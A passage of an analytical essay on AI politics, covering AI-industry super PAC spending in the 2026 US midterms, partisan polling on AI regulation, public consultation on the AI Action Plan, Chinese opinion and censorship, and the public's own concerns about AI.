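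The published figures leave much of Leading the Future's money unexplained. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises Sledge's findings, says the network had spent $7.4 million on general-election races by 26 October and still held $34 million. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, a summary of TechCrunch's reporting, puts the network's spending on primaries at $27.4 million. Together, these come to about $35 million, but the network had taken in at least $125 million and had $34 million left, so at least $91 million had gone out. State races, staff and issue advertising may explain part of the difference. The network also routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and a watchdog group alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

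### Advertisements about something else

Koltai analysed more than 300 online video campaigns for and against candidates. In Utah, Think Big praised the Democrat Ben McAdams for having "fought back against MAGA", Trump's political movement. In Texas, American Mission called the Republican Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior". Leading the Future funded both messages. Public First's committees similarly backed the Republican Carlos De La Cruz and the Democrat Colin Allred in Texas, with messages aimed at each party's voters.

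None of those four advertisements mentioned AI. *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026) reports that the networks' television and digital advertising in nearly 50 races largely avoided the subject.

An advertisement that never mentions AI is unlikely to change anyone's opinion of AI, but it can help decide who sits in Congress. It can also show other members how much a rich network can help its allies or hurt its opponents. The industry therefore seems to have spent the money more to influence legislators than to change public opinion.

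Both the network and its critics have described its strategy in ways that fit this reading. According to UA.News, Leading the Future preferred primaries because it thought it could build candidates' name recognition there and shape their approach to AI policy. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of the industry, said the network wanted to "intimidate" lawmakers so that they would not take political risks on AI safety, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*.

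Leading the Future and Public First probably said little about AI because their strategists expected other subjects to win more votes. Voters' dislike of AI could explain Leading the Future's silence, but Public First was almost as quiet, even though its demand for stricter rules is popular. In a Republican primary in Utah, for example, Public First spent more than $950,000 supporting Representative Celeste Maloy against Phil Lyman, and one advertisement for her quoted President Trump's praise. The two candidates had voiced similar concerns about a proposed local data centre. Public First said it backed Maloy for her work on AI regulation, but Lyman suspected it did so because Chris Stewart, a co-founder of the group, had been her predecessor in Congress.

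Some smaller groups did campaign openly on AI in the autumn. Guardrails Alliance, a pro-regulation super PAC launched in June, attacked candidates of both parties over their positions on AI, and Tomorrow Together, a Democratic group, attacked Republicans' records.

### The race against Alex Bores

The two networks mostly spent on different races. The main exception was the Democratic primary of 23 June in New York's 12th Congressional District, in Manhattan, where Representative Jerry Nadler was retiring. By Sledge's count, the networks spent $21.3 million there for or against one candidate, Alex Bores. That was 42% of their primary spending.

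Bores was a member of the New York State Assembly and a former data scientist at the software company Palantir. He had sponsored the RAISE Act, a state law that requires major AI companies to disclose their safety protocols and promptly report safety incidents. His opponents included Micah Lasher, a fellow Assembly member; Jack Schlossberg, a member of the Kennedy family; and George Conway, a former Republican known for criticising Trump.

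Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million attacking Bores. In the advertisements the Los Angeles Times describes, it presented him as untrustworthy because he had support from technology billionaires, and did not argue that the RAISE Act was a bad law. In 2022 a super PAC belonging to Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency executive later convicted of fraud, had spent $100,000 to help elect Bores to the Assembly. One advertisement included the line, "Is that really who should be shaping AI safety for our kids?" The network was itself funded by technology billionaires, but it appealed to voters' suspicion of such donors and assumed that those voters wanted AI safety.

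Public First did discuss AI policy in its advertising, saying that Bores had seen as a computer engineer how dangerous unregulated AI could be and had written the law to "hold big tech accountable". Stan puts the network's spending on Bores at about $15 million, though Sledge's total implies about $13 million. A separate super PAC, Dream NYC, added more than $1.7 million. Its two largest donors work on AI safety, one at Anthropic and the other at OpenAI.

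Bores came second to Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. If the attacks on Bores moved votes, many of those votes went from one supporter of AI safety to another. Some of the coverage still treated the result as a victory for the industry's money, although the side backing Bores spent more. Nobody knows how Bores would have done without either campaign, because every voter in the district was exposed to both.

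The spending's effect on the agenda is easier to see than its effect on votes. Bores said it "really served to elevate the issue of AI". NDTV Profit reported that the race mobilised AI safety advocates, and that OpenAI's employees objected so strongly that Greg Brockman withdrew a second gift of $25 million to Leading the Future, the network that backed Bores's opponents. In October, Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said he would not give again, and Sam Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

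### Forty-one wins out of 48

After the primaries, both networks largely withdrew. By late October, only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, according to Sledge's analysis of election filings and independent race ratings. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats.

Its largest late spending was on Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina. In September the network announced a $2 million campaign for Republican Senate candidates in four states, including hers. As her lead shrank, American Mission and a new, closely linked super PAC called Building the Future raised their combined spending on her to $4.8 million. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, ran advertisements calling her "Data Center Darline". Graham lost with 46.5% of the vote in a state that Trump had won by 18 points two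 years earlier. American Mission had also spent more than $500,000 each on Republicans in Montana and North Carolina, who lost too.

Of the 48 congressional candidates backed by Leading the Future, 41 won, according to NDTV Profit's count in the days after the election. Two of the network's races were still undecided, so its final total is between 41 and 43 wins, or 85% to 90%. Public First's candidates won ten of 17 races, or 59%.

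These rates reflect the choice of races more than the power of the money. A network that backed 40 certain winners and lost all eight of its other races would still win 83% of the time. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows the same effect in the record of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which boasted of a success rate of about 92%. By White's count, Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were favourites but only ten of the 18 competitive races. Public First's lower rate doesn't prove that voters rejected its message either, since several of its losing candidates were Republicans in a bad year for Republicans.

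The spending was more successful in primaries. White's *Election results* covers 88 seats where crypto and AI super PACs spent money in the primaries, and finds that the spending achieved its aim in 80, though many of those primaries were safe bets. Advertising can have more effect in primaries because they usually draw fewer voters than general elections, the candidates often agree on most things, and nobody can choose by party label. In a safe district, a few thousand primary voters can in effect choose the member of Congress. In Montana, Al Olszewski lost a Republican primary by 30 points to an opponent who had $877,000 of help from a super PAC funded by Brockman. In North Carolina, Representative Valerie Foushee had more than $1.6 million of help from Public First and narrowly held off a progressive challenger.

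Helping to elect a candidate does not guarantee that candidate's support. Donalds won in Florida and endorsed state AI regulations that Leading the Future's funders oppose. McAdams, one of the network's main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails and said AI could cure cancer but "could also destroy our kids". Representative Jimmy Panetta of California, who received nearly $600,000 in help, stayed closer to the network's position and stressed innovation and competitiveness.

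### What voters told the pollsters

CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* reports the network's exit poll of thousands of voters, conducted on election day and in the preceding weeks. Most thought AI was doing more harm than good, in line with NBC's exit poll. Over half called AI data centres a major factor in their vote, though other issues mattered more. Large majorities opposed building a data centre in their community.

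Those majorities included most Republicans, who still voted mainly for Republican candidates. For them at least, opinion about AI did not outweigh party. Their views on AI may have made some less enthusiastic or kept a few at home, but exit polls don't include people who did not vote.

In October, Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, and Guardrails Action polled more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio. About 85% were very or somewhat concerned about AI companies and technology executives spending money to influence the midterms, compared with roughly 72% for spending by the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC. Around three-quarters, including about three in five Republicans, said they would be less likely to support a candidate with funding from super PACs backed by AI companies or their executives.

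The poll's sponsor, Guardrails Action, had a direct interest in that result. It campaigns for strong AI rules, and its executive director, Shaunna Thomas, also founded Guardrails Alliance, which was spending money against candidates at the time. She used the poll to warn candidates that they sought the industry's support "at their own peril", and high numbers make that warning more persuasive.

The question also depends on knowledge that few voters have, because names like American Mission and Jobs and Democracy don't show who is paying. Hostility to AI money can lose a candidate votes only if someone tells voters about the money, as Andrews did in South Carolina. The question's wording also covers Anthropic's side as well as OpenAI's, so if three-quarters of voters meant what they said, Public First's help should have hurt Bores too.

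### Did voters resist the money?

The national swing to the Democrats, who took control of Congress in November, makes it hard to infer from the results that the AI industry's spending failed to move voters. Supporters of regulation drew that inference because the industry spent heavily, its most visible candidates lost, and voters still distrusted AI. But given the swing, a Republican with no AI money might also have lost in South Carolina. PBS News' *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026) reports an AP survey in which most voters appeared exasperated with Trump, and CBS News attributes much of the Republican defeat to the economy. According to Edwards-Levy (2026), in *Inside the coalition that powered Democrats’ midterm victory*, the voters who elected the Democrats agreed on opposing Trump but were split over which issues mattered most. The swing was also larger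 than forecasters expected. Yglesias (2026), in *Slow Boring candidates won the midterms*, puts the national climate a little over four points more Democratic than public information had suggested.

Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) tried to isolate the effect of AI by rating every member of Congress from sceptic to booster. Of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the time of publication, 13 were boosters. This figure needs to be compared with the share of boosters among the Republicans who won. If 80% of all House Republicans were boosters, one would expect 12 of the 15 losers to be boosters by chance.

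Better evidence comes from survey researchers' August poll of 1,000 adults, reported in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*. People who opposed data centres were more likely to intend to vote Democratic, even after the researchers accounted for party, ideology and demographics. The issue may have won Democrats votes, or people who had already decided to vote for a Democrat may have adopted that candidate's view of data centres. Interviewing the same people early and late in the campaign could have distinguished the two explanations.

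A national move away from Republicans cannot have cost Representative Jimmy Gomez of California his seat, because he is a Democrat. Guardrails Alliance campaigned against him and supported Angela Gonzalez-Torres, the challenger who beat him, with $300,000. Because an outside group with a position on AI spent heavily in the race, his defeat is a doubtful example of voters acting on their own.

The industry's retreat also meant there was hardly a campaign for voters to resist, so the result would have looked much the same whether they were stubborn or easily led. Koltai notes that political advertising in 2026 passed $11 billion. The AI super PACs' $79 million was less than 1% of that, little of it went to contested races in the autumn, and few of the advertisements made a case about AI. The experiments on AI messages suggest that even a campaign that argued its case openly would have moved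 opinion by only a fraction of a point.

Industry-linked money also supported some of the winners whom campaigners cite as proof of voters' independence. Public First helped elect Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who wrote two of the country's most sweeping state AI laws. Many voters in those districts probably wanted stricter rules for their own reasons. But their choice matched Anthropic's published position, so it can't show that they were independent of the industry as a whole.

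A fairer test would compare the results of similar candidates in similar districts, with and without AI money, after allowing for the swing. In Graham's race, the margin shifted by 18 to 25 points from Trump's victory. If Republicans in comparable states without AI money suffered shifts of the same size, the $4.8 million made no visible difference. If their shifts were much smaller, the "Data Center Darline" attack may have worked, though her other weaknesses as a candidate could equally explain the gap.

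The best evidence that the public had some power is the behaviour of the donors and strategists. Brockman and Conway withdrew their support while the network still had tens of millions of dollars, and the campaign finance experts Sledge interviewed thought the super PACs had realised how unpopular AI had become. The donors and strategists were responding to what they expected voters to do, much as Kennedy did over Vietnam. Voters can have this kind of influence even if they didn't reach their opinion independently, as long as politicians and donors believe they hold it strongly.

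### Quiet and noisy issues

The political scientist Pepper Culpepper argued in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) that companies get their way most reliably on issues that few voters follow, which may help explain this pattern. His main cases were the rules on hostile takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. Such rules are technical, so legislators defer to managers' expertise, reporters seldom challenge it, and lobbyists can settle the details in private. Once voters start paying attention to an issue, as they did with executive pay, politicians worry more about voters than about executives, and expertise and access help companies much less.

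Advertisements that never mention AI suit quiet politics because they earn one legislator's gratitude, or another's fear, without prompting anyone to ask what the donor wants. The attack on Bores, who wrote a little-known state law, instead made him a national story. By November, Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, thought members of Congress would be "much more frightened" of being on the wrong side of voters than of pro-AI spending. Donalds's decision to support state regulation is what one would expect if he had made the same calculation.

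But most of the public debate in 2026 was about data centres. Few voters probably had a view on how quickly a company should report a safety incident, or which models a licensing rule should cover. A member of Congress could campaign against a data centre at home and then help to weaken a bill on frontier AI without attracting much notice. If Culpepper is right, the industry will lose influence over data centres but keep much of its influence over frontier AI rules, which matter more for frontier risk.

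Opponents of regulation in the industry also have the easier task, because they only need to block legislation, while a federal law must pass both chambers and avoid a veto. Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, pointed out after the election that AI regulation cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate. The network still had just over $20 million and said it would spend again in 2028.

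Culpepper's argument fits Anthropic less well. He assumed that businesses benefit when an issue gets little public attention, but Anthropic said it gave money to Public First Action partly to make AI policy more salient. If frontier regulation becomes a prominent public issue, Leading the Future will probably lose influence, but another AI company will have helped draw that attention. The next attempt to override state AI laws should test Culpepper's theory more clearly than the midterms did. If he is right, the attempt will do better as a clause in a long military spending bill than as a separate vote that the public can follow.

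## Do governments lead public opinion on AI or respond to it?

The first attempt to override state AI laws was a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which Republicans in Congress added to President Trump's long tax and spending bill in 2025. States that passed AI regulations would have lost access to $500 million in federal money for broadband and AI infrastructure. The moratorium still drew public opposition, including from 17 Republican governors, according to *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* (Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues, 2025). The Senate removed it by 99 votes to one. A second attempt, through a military spending bill, also failed.

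A government can influence the debate about a law even when it cannot pass it. It can make public statements, and reporters cover a president's more reliably than a company's. It can also choose whom to consult when it makes policy. Some governments can control information too, by keeping documents secret or removing what citizens write. The American government relies mostly on the first two methods, while the Chinese government uses all three.

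### The race with China

Since its first week in January 2025, Trump's second administration has presented AI as a contest that America must win. That week, Trump signed an executive order to remove barriers to American leadership in AI. In February, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. The administration's AI Action Plan, published that July, was titled *Winning the Race*.

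In December 2025, after Congress refused to block state AI laws, Trump signed an order threatening to withhold federal broadband money from states whose AI rules his administration considered a hindrance. Reyner (2025), in *Fabrizio Poll*, quotes the order's reasoning: "To win, United States AI companies must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation."

Trump's language hardened in the months before the midterms. According to ABC News' *Trump breaks with many Republican midterm candidates, voters on key tech issues* (2026), he wrote in August that communities opposing data centres "want to be backwards and poor". In September, as the heads of AI companies called for a slower pace, he dismissed the warnings as a "hoax" and argued that federal regulation would put America at a disadvantage to China.

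On 29 September he signed an accord with OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and xAI, under which the companies would, in his words, "self-police". The accord is voluntary, so it fits his opposition to binding rules, but it fits less well with the claim that the danger is a hoax, since companies would then have no need to police themselves.

The argument that America is in an AI race with China gives a government an advantage over its critics, because few citizens can judge how close Chinese laboratories are to American ones. They depend on officials and companies for this information, and both have reasons to describe the race as close.

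### Did Republican voters follow?

If voters take their views from their party's leader, Republicans should have become less worried about AI after Trump returned to office. Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI and its impact* (2026) gives the best series for checking this, because Pew has asked the same question every year. The table shows what share of each party, including independents who lean towards it, felt more concerned than excited about AI's growing use in daily life.

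| Year | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 45% | 31% |
| 2022 | 45% | 31% |
| 2023 | 59% | 46% |
| 2024 | 55% | 46% |
| 2025 | 50% | 51% |
| 2026 | 49% | 56% |

In 2023, Republicans were more worried about AI than Democrats by 13 points. By June 2026, Democrats were more worried by seven points. Half of that 20-point swing came from Republicans becoming less worried and half from Democrats becoming more worried.

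The timing only partly supports the idea that Trump caused the ten-point fall in Republican concern. Four points of the fall came by 2024, when Joe Biden was still president, although Trump was already running against him. Another five came between the 2024 and 2025 surveys. Concern fell by one point in the year to June 2026, when the administration was campaigning hardest against state regulation. Pew's latest survey came before Trump used the word "hoax", so it can't show whether that had any effect.

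The ideological pattern looks more like people following cues from party leaders. Concern fell by 14 points among conservative Republicans and rose by 18 among liberal Democrats, while moderates in both parties barely changed. Strong partisans tend to follow politics closely, so they would be the first to learn where their leaders stood. Democrats may also have reacted against Trump, in which case he influenced public opinion, but not in the way he wanted. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of Democrats expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 58% to 75%, while the Republican share slipped from 70% to 68%.

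Cues seem to have had much less effect on what Republicans want done. In their April 2025 poll, Eichen and colleagues expected a partisan divide over regulation but found majorities for strict rules in both parties. Party made no significant difference once they accounted for age, income, ideology and other characteristics. Three polls from autumn 2026 show whether that agreement lasted. *Trump and AI* (2026), a one-page document that names no pollster, describes an online survey of 1,007 likely voters on 15 and 16 September. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports on a national survey by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AJC poll* (2026) surveyed 1,000 likely voters in Georgia from 7 to 15 October, after Trump had signed the accord.

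| Poll | Position | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eichen and colleagues, April 2025 | Government should strictly regulate AI | 54% | 66% |
| *Trump and AI*, September 2026 | Safety should come before innovation | 73% | 80% |
| Los Angeles Times, October 2026 | AI is developing too fast | About half | About three-quarters |
| The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, October 2026 | Government should do more, rather than leave companies to regulate themselves | 61% | 82% |

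The questions differ, so the table doesn't show a trend. But on each question, about half or more of Republicans took a position at odds with the president's. The Georgia result is the most direct evidence of this, because the question offered self-regulation as the alternative about a week after Trump endorsed it.

### Federal limits to state law

The debate over whether Washington should override state AI laws is a more specific test of government influence on opinion, because Trump clearly favored overriding them. In January 2026, a month after his order, the Institute for Family Studies published a survey of almost 6,200 Americans. In it, 62% of voters thought states should be free to regulate how businesses and households use AI.

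The institute also ran an experiment on how voters respond to candidates' positions on AI. It told each respondent that either the Republican or the Democratic candidate in their district held one of three positions: making AI companies liable for harm to children, limiting state AI laws, or speeding up permits for power plants that supply data centres. It assigned the party and position at random, then asked whether this made the respondent more or less likely to vote for that candidate. The institute acknowledges that people are poor judges of how they will vote.

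Republicans nationally were roughly neutral about candidates who wanted to limit state laws. But Republican voters strongly disliked Republican candidates who took this position in the 17 states where Trump had done best in 2024, and liked them in the states where he had done worst.

Trump's position was the same in every state, so it can't easily explain why Republicans in Louisiana and California responded differently. A simpler explanation is that a federal override takes power from state governments, which Republicans run in Louisiana and Democrats run in California. These voters seem to have worked out whom the policy would hurt instead of just following a leader, though their reasoning has little to do with the risks of AI. The finding also contradicts the institute's own conclusion that no pro-AI position wins votes for politicians.

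Which position wins a majority depends on how the question is worded. Soon after the order, the polling firm Fabrizio Ward asked 1,000 voters, on behalf of the group Building America's Future, whether they preferred one national standard or different standards set by each state. The national standard won by 53% to 33%, according to Reyner, and led by double digits among both Trump voters and Kamala Harris voters. The Harris voters were unlikely to be taking their cue from Trump. The results of the rival polls in November 2025 had also varied with the wording.

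The institute also showed voters quotations without naming the speakers. One gave the administration's argument in the words of David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, who wanted to help American companies win by "getting a lot of red tape out of the way". Of the voters who read it, 35% agreed and 21% disagreed. By comparison, 44% agreed with a statement by the Republican senator Josh Hawley that AI works against "the working man", and 60% agreed with one by Pope Leo XIV that AI's builders should cultivate moral discernment. This is not a clean comparison of arguments for and against regulation, because the statements differ in subject and tone, and few people will dispute the pope's.

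### Loyal to Trump, wary of AI

A leader's supporters are the people most likely to follow his cues, because they trust him and have partisan reasons to agree with him. If even they don't follow his cues, those cues are unlikely to explain everyone else's opinions.

The gap extends to Republicans who approve of President Trump. In *Trump and AI*, 77% of Republicans approved of his performance in office and 73% put safety before innovation, contrary to the priority he had been defending all summer. Since those shares add up to 150%, at least half of Republicans must have held both views.

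Many of them may not have known that they disagreed with Trump. In the same poll, only 42% of Republicans thought he put innovation first, while 28% thought he put safety first and 30% were unsure. When asked about his handling of AI, 42% had no opinion. In Zaller's terms, many Republicans had not received Trump's message, so its failure to change their minds is weak evidence that they resisted it.

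By a rough calculation, a clearer message from Trump could reduce the Republican majority for safety from 73% to about 65%. Suppose the 58% of Republicans who did not think he put innovation first learned that he does. If 73% of that group put safety first, like Republicans as a whole, those safety supporters make up about 42% of the party. The estimate assumes that one in five of them would switch to his side, the same persuasion rate as in the earlier leaflet example. More than half of them would have to switch to eliminate the majority.

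Republicans who wanted caution on AI could also find prominent members of their party who agreed with them. Hawley attacked AI, and the governors defended their states' right to regulate it. ABC News reports that Mike Rogers, the party's Senate candidate in Michigan, called for slowing AI down so that government could catch up, and for a one-year halt to new data centres in the state. The polls therefore count against the idea that Republicans follow the president on AI, but they don't show whether some follow other politicians.

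The race with China seems to be Trump's most effective argument. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) cites a September *Politico* poll in which 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but they were split over whether it was acceptable to slow down and risk falling behind. Trump's voters were particularly keen to keep America's lead. In the poll by the Associated Press and NORC, slightly fewer than half of adults called competing with China highly important, while about eight in ten said the same of keeping AI under human control. Republicans gave competition more weight than Democrats did.

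Poll results here also depend on the options offered. In December 2025, Fox News asked voters to choose between developing AI carefully to manage the risks and developing it rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China, and eight in ten chose careful development. Fox didn't tell them that America might lose its lead as a result. When *Politico* included that trade-off in its question, respondents were much more evenly divided. If Trump persuades voters that every safeguard puts that lead at risk, the gap between him and his party could narrow even if voters remain just as afraid of AI.

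Republicans also trust the government more while their party controls it. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025) reports that 54% of Republicans trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 36% of Democrats. Fox News (2026) found in January that 57% of supporters of Trump's MAGA movement had confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI, compared with 36% of all voters. People with this confidence might accept the September accord as sufficient regulation because they trust the president who signed it.

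The gap could also close if Trump moved toward voters. Within weeks of calling the warnings a hoax, he appeared with the companies that had issued them and signed a safety accord. The midterms were five weeks away, and he may have been responding to voters, two-thirds of whom disapproved of his handling of AI in the survey by the Associated Press and NORC. He may equally have been responding to the companies, or to the incidents they had disclosed. The accord's timing can't settle this, but he would have had less need of it if he had expected his party to follow him.

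### Who gets an invitation

When Vance told his Paris audience that he had not come to discuss AI safety, he was distancing himself from an earlier summit on the risks of frontier AI. The British government held that summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and invited about 100 politicians, executives, researchers and campaigners. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the summit's declaration.

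More than 100 trade unions, campaign groups and individuals wrote to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, to complain that the summit left out the communities and workers most affected by AI. A few civil society organisations attended, and the declaration mentioned bias and privacy as well as catastrophe, but the government had chosen both the guests and the subject. The week's best-known public conversation was Sunak's on-stage interview, after the summit, with Elon Musk, who owned an AI company.

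The Trump administration took a more open approach in 2025, at least formally. On 6 February it invited anyone to comment on what its AI Action Plan should contain, and it received 10,068 responses by the 15 March deadline. Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) analysed them in a Harvard study, *The People Have Spoken*. They closely read 45 submissions from technology companies, investors, trade associations, other businesses, universities and campaign groups. They used a language model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, to label the full set, after comparing its labels with those from OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. The two models agreed on the type of sender about 99% of the time and on the sender's general outlook about 85% of the time.

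The model assigned each comment up to two of six outlooks: acceleration, responsible AI, openness, safety, the public interest and national security. The final dataset contained 16 comments from large technology companies, 249 from smaller ones and investors, and 9,318 from "civil society". That last category covers 97% of the comments, but it includes not only private citizens but also governments, companies outside the technology industry, and the trade associations that lobby for business. In one correction, the researchers moved a Microsoft engineer from industry to civil society because the engineer was giving a personal opinion.

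Carvão and colleagues found that companies and investors mostly asked for infrastructure, light regulation and a federal override of state laws, but disagreed about much else. Microsoft and IBM emphasised trust and documentation, Meta wanted support for open models, and investors opposed almost any new obligation on start-ups. Anthropic was almost alone in asking for mandatory tests of dangerous capabilities. Civil rights groups and academics wanted bias audits, legal remedies for people harmed by AI, and freedom for states to experiment. The researchers considered the agreement between industry and civil society limited and mostly rhetorical.

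People who answer a federal notice are volunteers with unusually strong views, so the comments are not the representative snapshot of American opinion that the paper calls them. The paper also discarded 485 comments as unserious, off-topic or too vague, including one that said AI "has no place in the future of America", because such a comment gives officials nothing to act on. But a wish to have no AI at all is one of the few opinions that no company or party was promoting, so these may be some of the most informative comments for measuring independence. Another 463 comments fitted only one outlook. Most of them were hostile to AI, and many called its use of copyrighted work theft.

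The paper appeared in June 2025, a month before the Action Plan, so it compares the submissions with one another but not with the plan. The plan advised federal agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding funding, which was milder than the federal override of state rules that companies had requested. It supported open models, as Meta and IBM had asked, and government testing for national security risks, as Anthropic had asked. It offered no new copyright protection to the writers and artists who had complained of theft.

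Trump's December order also shares some wording with the submissions. OpenAI had warned of a "patchwork of regulations", and the investment firm General Catalyst had said that a patchwork of state laws would hurt start-ups in particular. The order made both points. American businesses have used the word "patchwork" about state laws for decades, so it need not have come from these submissions. The administration had also announced its aim of removing barriers before it asked for comments. It may have agreed with the companies from the start, in which case the consultation gave it a public record of support for a decision it had already made.

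### Five million tweets

The public can also influence the government. Schiff looked for this influence in 4.9 million public Twitter messages with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 messages about AI from members of Congress, and 5,773 *New York Times* articles, all from January 2017 to December 2019. That period ended three years before ChatGPT made AI a widely discussed topic.

Schiff used keyword lists to sort these texts into one or more of three frames: innovation (growth and productivity), ethics (matters such as bias, rights and safety) and competition with other countries. Schiff then ran two kinds of lead-lag test on weekly totals. The first checked for links between two groups at a time within the same week. The second covered the public, Congress and the newspaper together, with delays of up to two weeks.

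The table shows the first test's estimates of how much one group's messages increased when the other group posted one standard deviation more messages than usual.

| Frame | Congress, when the public posted more | Public, when Congress posted more |
|---|---|---|
| All AI messages | +22.4% | +2.4% |
| Innovation | +20.2% | +1.7% |
| Ethics | +13.1% (not significant) | +2.8% (not significant) |
| Competition | +3.7% (not significant) | +1.4% (not significant) |

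The second test had similar results. Public attention to AI explained about 9% or 10% of the variation in congressional attention, and Congress had no detectable influence on the public. Legislators therefore seem to have followed the public's interest in AI, but the evidence is clear only for AI in general and for its economic promise. Schiff had expected that citizens might especially influence ethical questions, but found no support for this.

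The result for ethics does not rule out an effect, because the 13% estimate is not small and, with so few congressional messages, the study could easily have missed a real one. The study's sample of the public was people who added #AI to their posts. It probably included many who worked in technology or sold it, and Schiff suggests that they were keener on innovation than the academics and campaigners who worried about ethics. Congress may therefore have been responding partly to the industry's enthusiasts rather than to the wider public. The 22% increase measures attention rather than agreement, and amounts to only about one and a half extra messages a week from the whole of Congress.

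The competition frame followed a different pattern from the others. It grew from almost nothing to about a quarter of congressional messages on AI in three years, and the tests showed no sign that the public had prompted it. Schiff suggests that legislators may have taken their view of China from military and foreign policy experts. Officials were therefore seriously discussing the race with China years before Trump's second term, apparently without public pressure. This may help explain why Americans in 2026 still ranked competition with China well below human control of AI.

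### When the state can delete the reply

The Chinese government can remove a warning from the newspapers, which Trump can't do even if he calls it a hoax. In a 2013 paper, the political scientists Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts studied how the Chinese government censors social media. They collected posts from nearly 1,400 Chinese services before the censors could reach them, then checked which ones disappeared. The censors left a surprising amount of criticism of officials online. They mainly removed posts that might lead to collective action, including posts that supported the government.

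A Chinese citizen can probably complain about a chatbot, or even about AI policy, as long as she does not organise a protest. Chinese scientists have warned publicly about extreme risks, and several signed the one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI in 2023. But a campaign like the one against American data centres would be much harder to start in China, and citizens could not use an election to challenge the government's position.

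Official and commercial voices also dominate the discussion that remains. In *Contested Chinese Dreams of AI?*, Jing Zeng, Chung-hong Chan and Mike Schäfer compared articles about AI on the messaging platform WeChat with those in the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper. Companies and government agencies were the leading voices in both, even though WeChat lets private accounts publish, and the tone was largely favourable. The study predates ChatGPT, so the discussion may have changed since.

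Polls suggest that Chinese people are among the world's most enthusiastic about AI. In a 2024 survey by the polling company Ipsos, 83% of Chinese respondents thought that AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. That enthusiasm may be genuine, since many Chinese people have seen their lives improve as technology advanced, but it is hard to be sure. Ipsos's online sample in China is more urban, educated and prosperous than the general population. Foreign organisations need official approval and a licensed local partner to run surveys there, which discourages awkward questions. Because the government has made AI a national priority, respondents may also feel safer praising it.

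Researchers can estimate this last effect with a list experiment. Half the respondents see three harmless statements and say how many they agree with, but not which ones. The other half see the same three plus a sensitive one. If the first group agrees with 1.8 statements on average and the second with 2.3, about half of respondents must agree with the sensitive statement, though no individual has admitted it. Darrel Robinson and Marcus Tannenberg used this method in China in 2019 to measure support for the government. Their estimates were about 25 percentage points lower than the results of direct questions. People may be more candid about AI than about their rulers, so the same correction may not apply to polls about AI.

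The seven-country experiment by Lundgren and Tallberg protects respondents in a similar way, because nobody can tell which feature of a proposal decided a person's choice. Chinese respondents still showed a weaker preference for safety than people elsewhere, which suggests that fear of answering honestly is not the whole explanation. But honest answers can reflect only what respondents have been able to read, and a list experiment doesn't correct for that.

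Even without elections, the Chinese government sometimes responds to public anger about AI. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* published an investigation of how delivery companies' algorithms set delivery times so short that riders broke traffic laws and risked their lives. Millions of people read it, and the companies promised changes within days. Rules on recommendation algorithms that took effect in March 2022 required platforms to protect the rights of workers managed by these algorithms. The investigation may not have caused the rules, since the government was already tightening its control of technology companies. The riders' complaint concerned a harm that people could see on the street, and it did not challenge the state's ambition to lead the world in AI.

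## Does the public have its own agenda on AI?

The complaint about Chinese delivery algorithms did not start with a company or a government. Researchers can look for similar concerns in other countries by comparing the dangers elites stress with those people name unprompted. Americans and Britons mostly name jobs, fakes and, more recently, electricity bills. Some also fear that humans will lose control of AI, but they seldom act on that fear.

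### Jobs head both lists

For *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (2025), Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues asked 330 Americans to write down their hopes and fears about AI before showing them anyone else's. The sample resembled the US population in age, sex, ethnicity and political leaning. The researchers compared the answers with interviews of 100 people TIME magazine named in 2023 as the most influential in AI. The table lists each group's five most common themes, with the number of mentions.

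| Rank | Public | Influential people in AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fewer jobs (144) | Fewer jobs (13) |
| 2 | Better medicine and other social services (74) | Loss of privacy (12) |
| 3 | Irresponsible use of AI (66) | Irresponsible use and the need for oversight (11) |
| 4 | Higher productivity (65) | Innovation (10) |
| 5 | Misinformation (55) | Global conflict (8) |

Jobs are the top concern for both the public and the influential group, either because people took the worry from prominent figures or because both groups noticed the same danger. The differences between the two lists are better evidence of whether the public has its own agenda. Misinformation, which for most participants meant deepfakes, is a main theme for the public but not for the influential group. The public's main themes also leave out conflict between countries, which governments often discuss.

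Moreira and colleagues conclude that the public fears AI getting out of control while influential people stress regulation. Their counts give this conclusion only limited support, because loss of control is not one of the public's five main themes. It came up 15 times among the most fearful white participants, for example.

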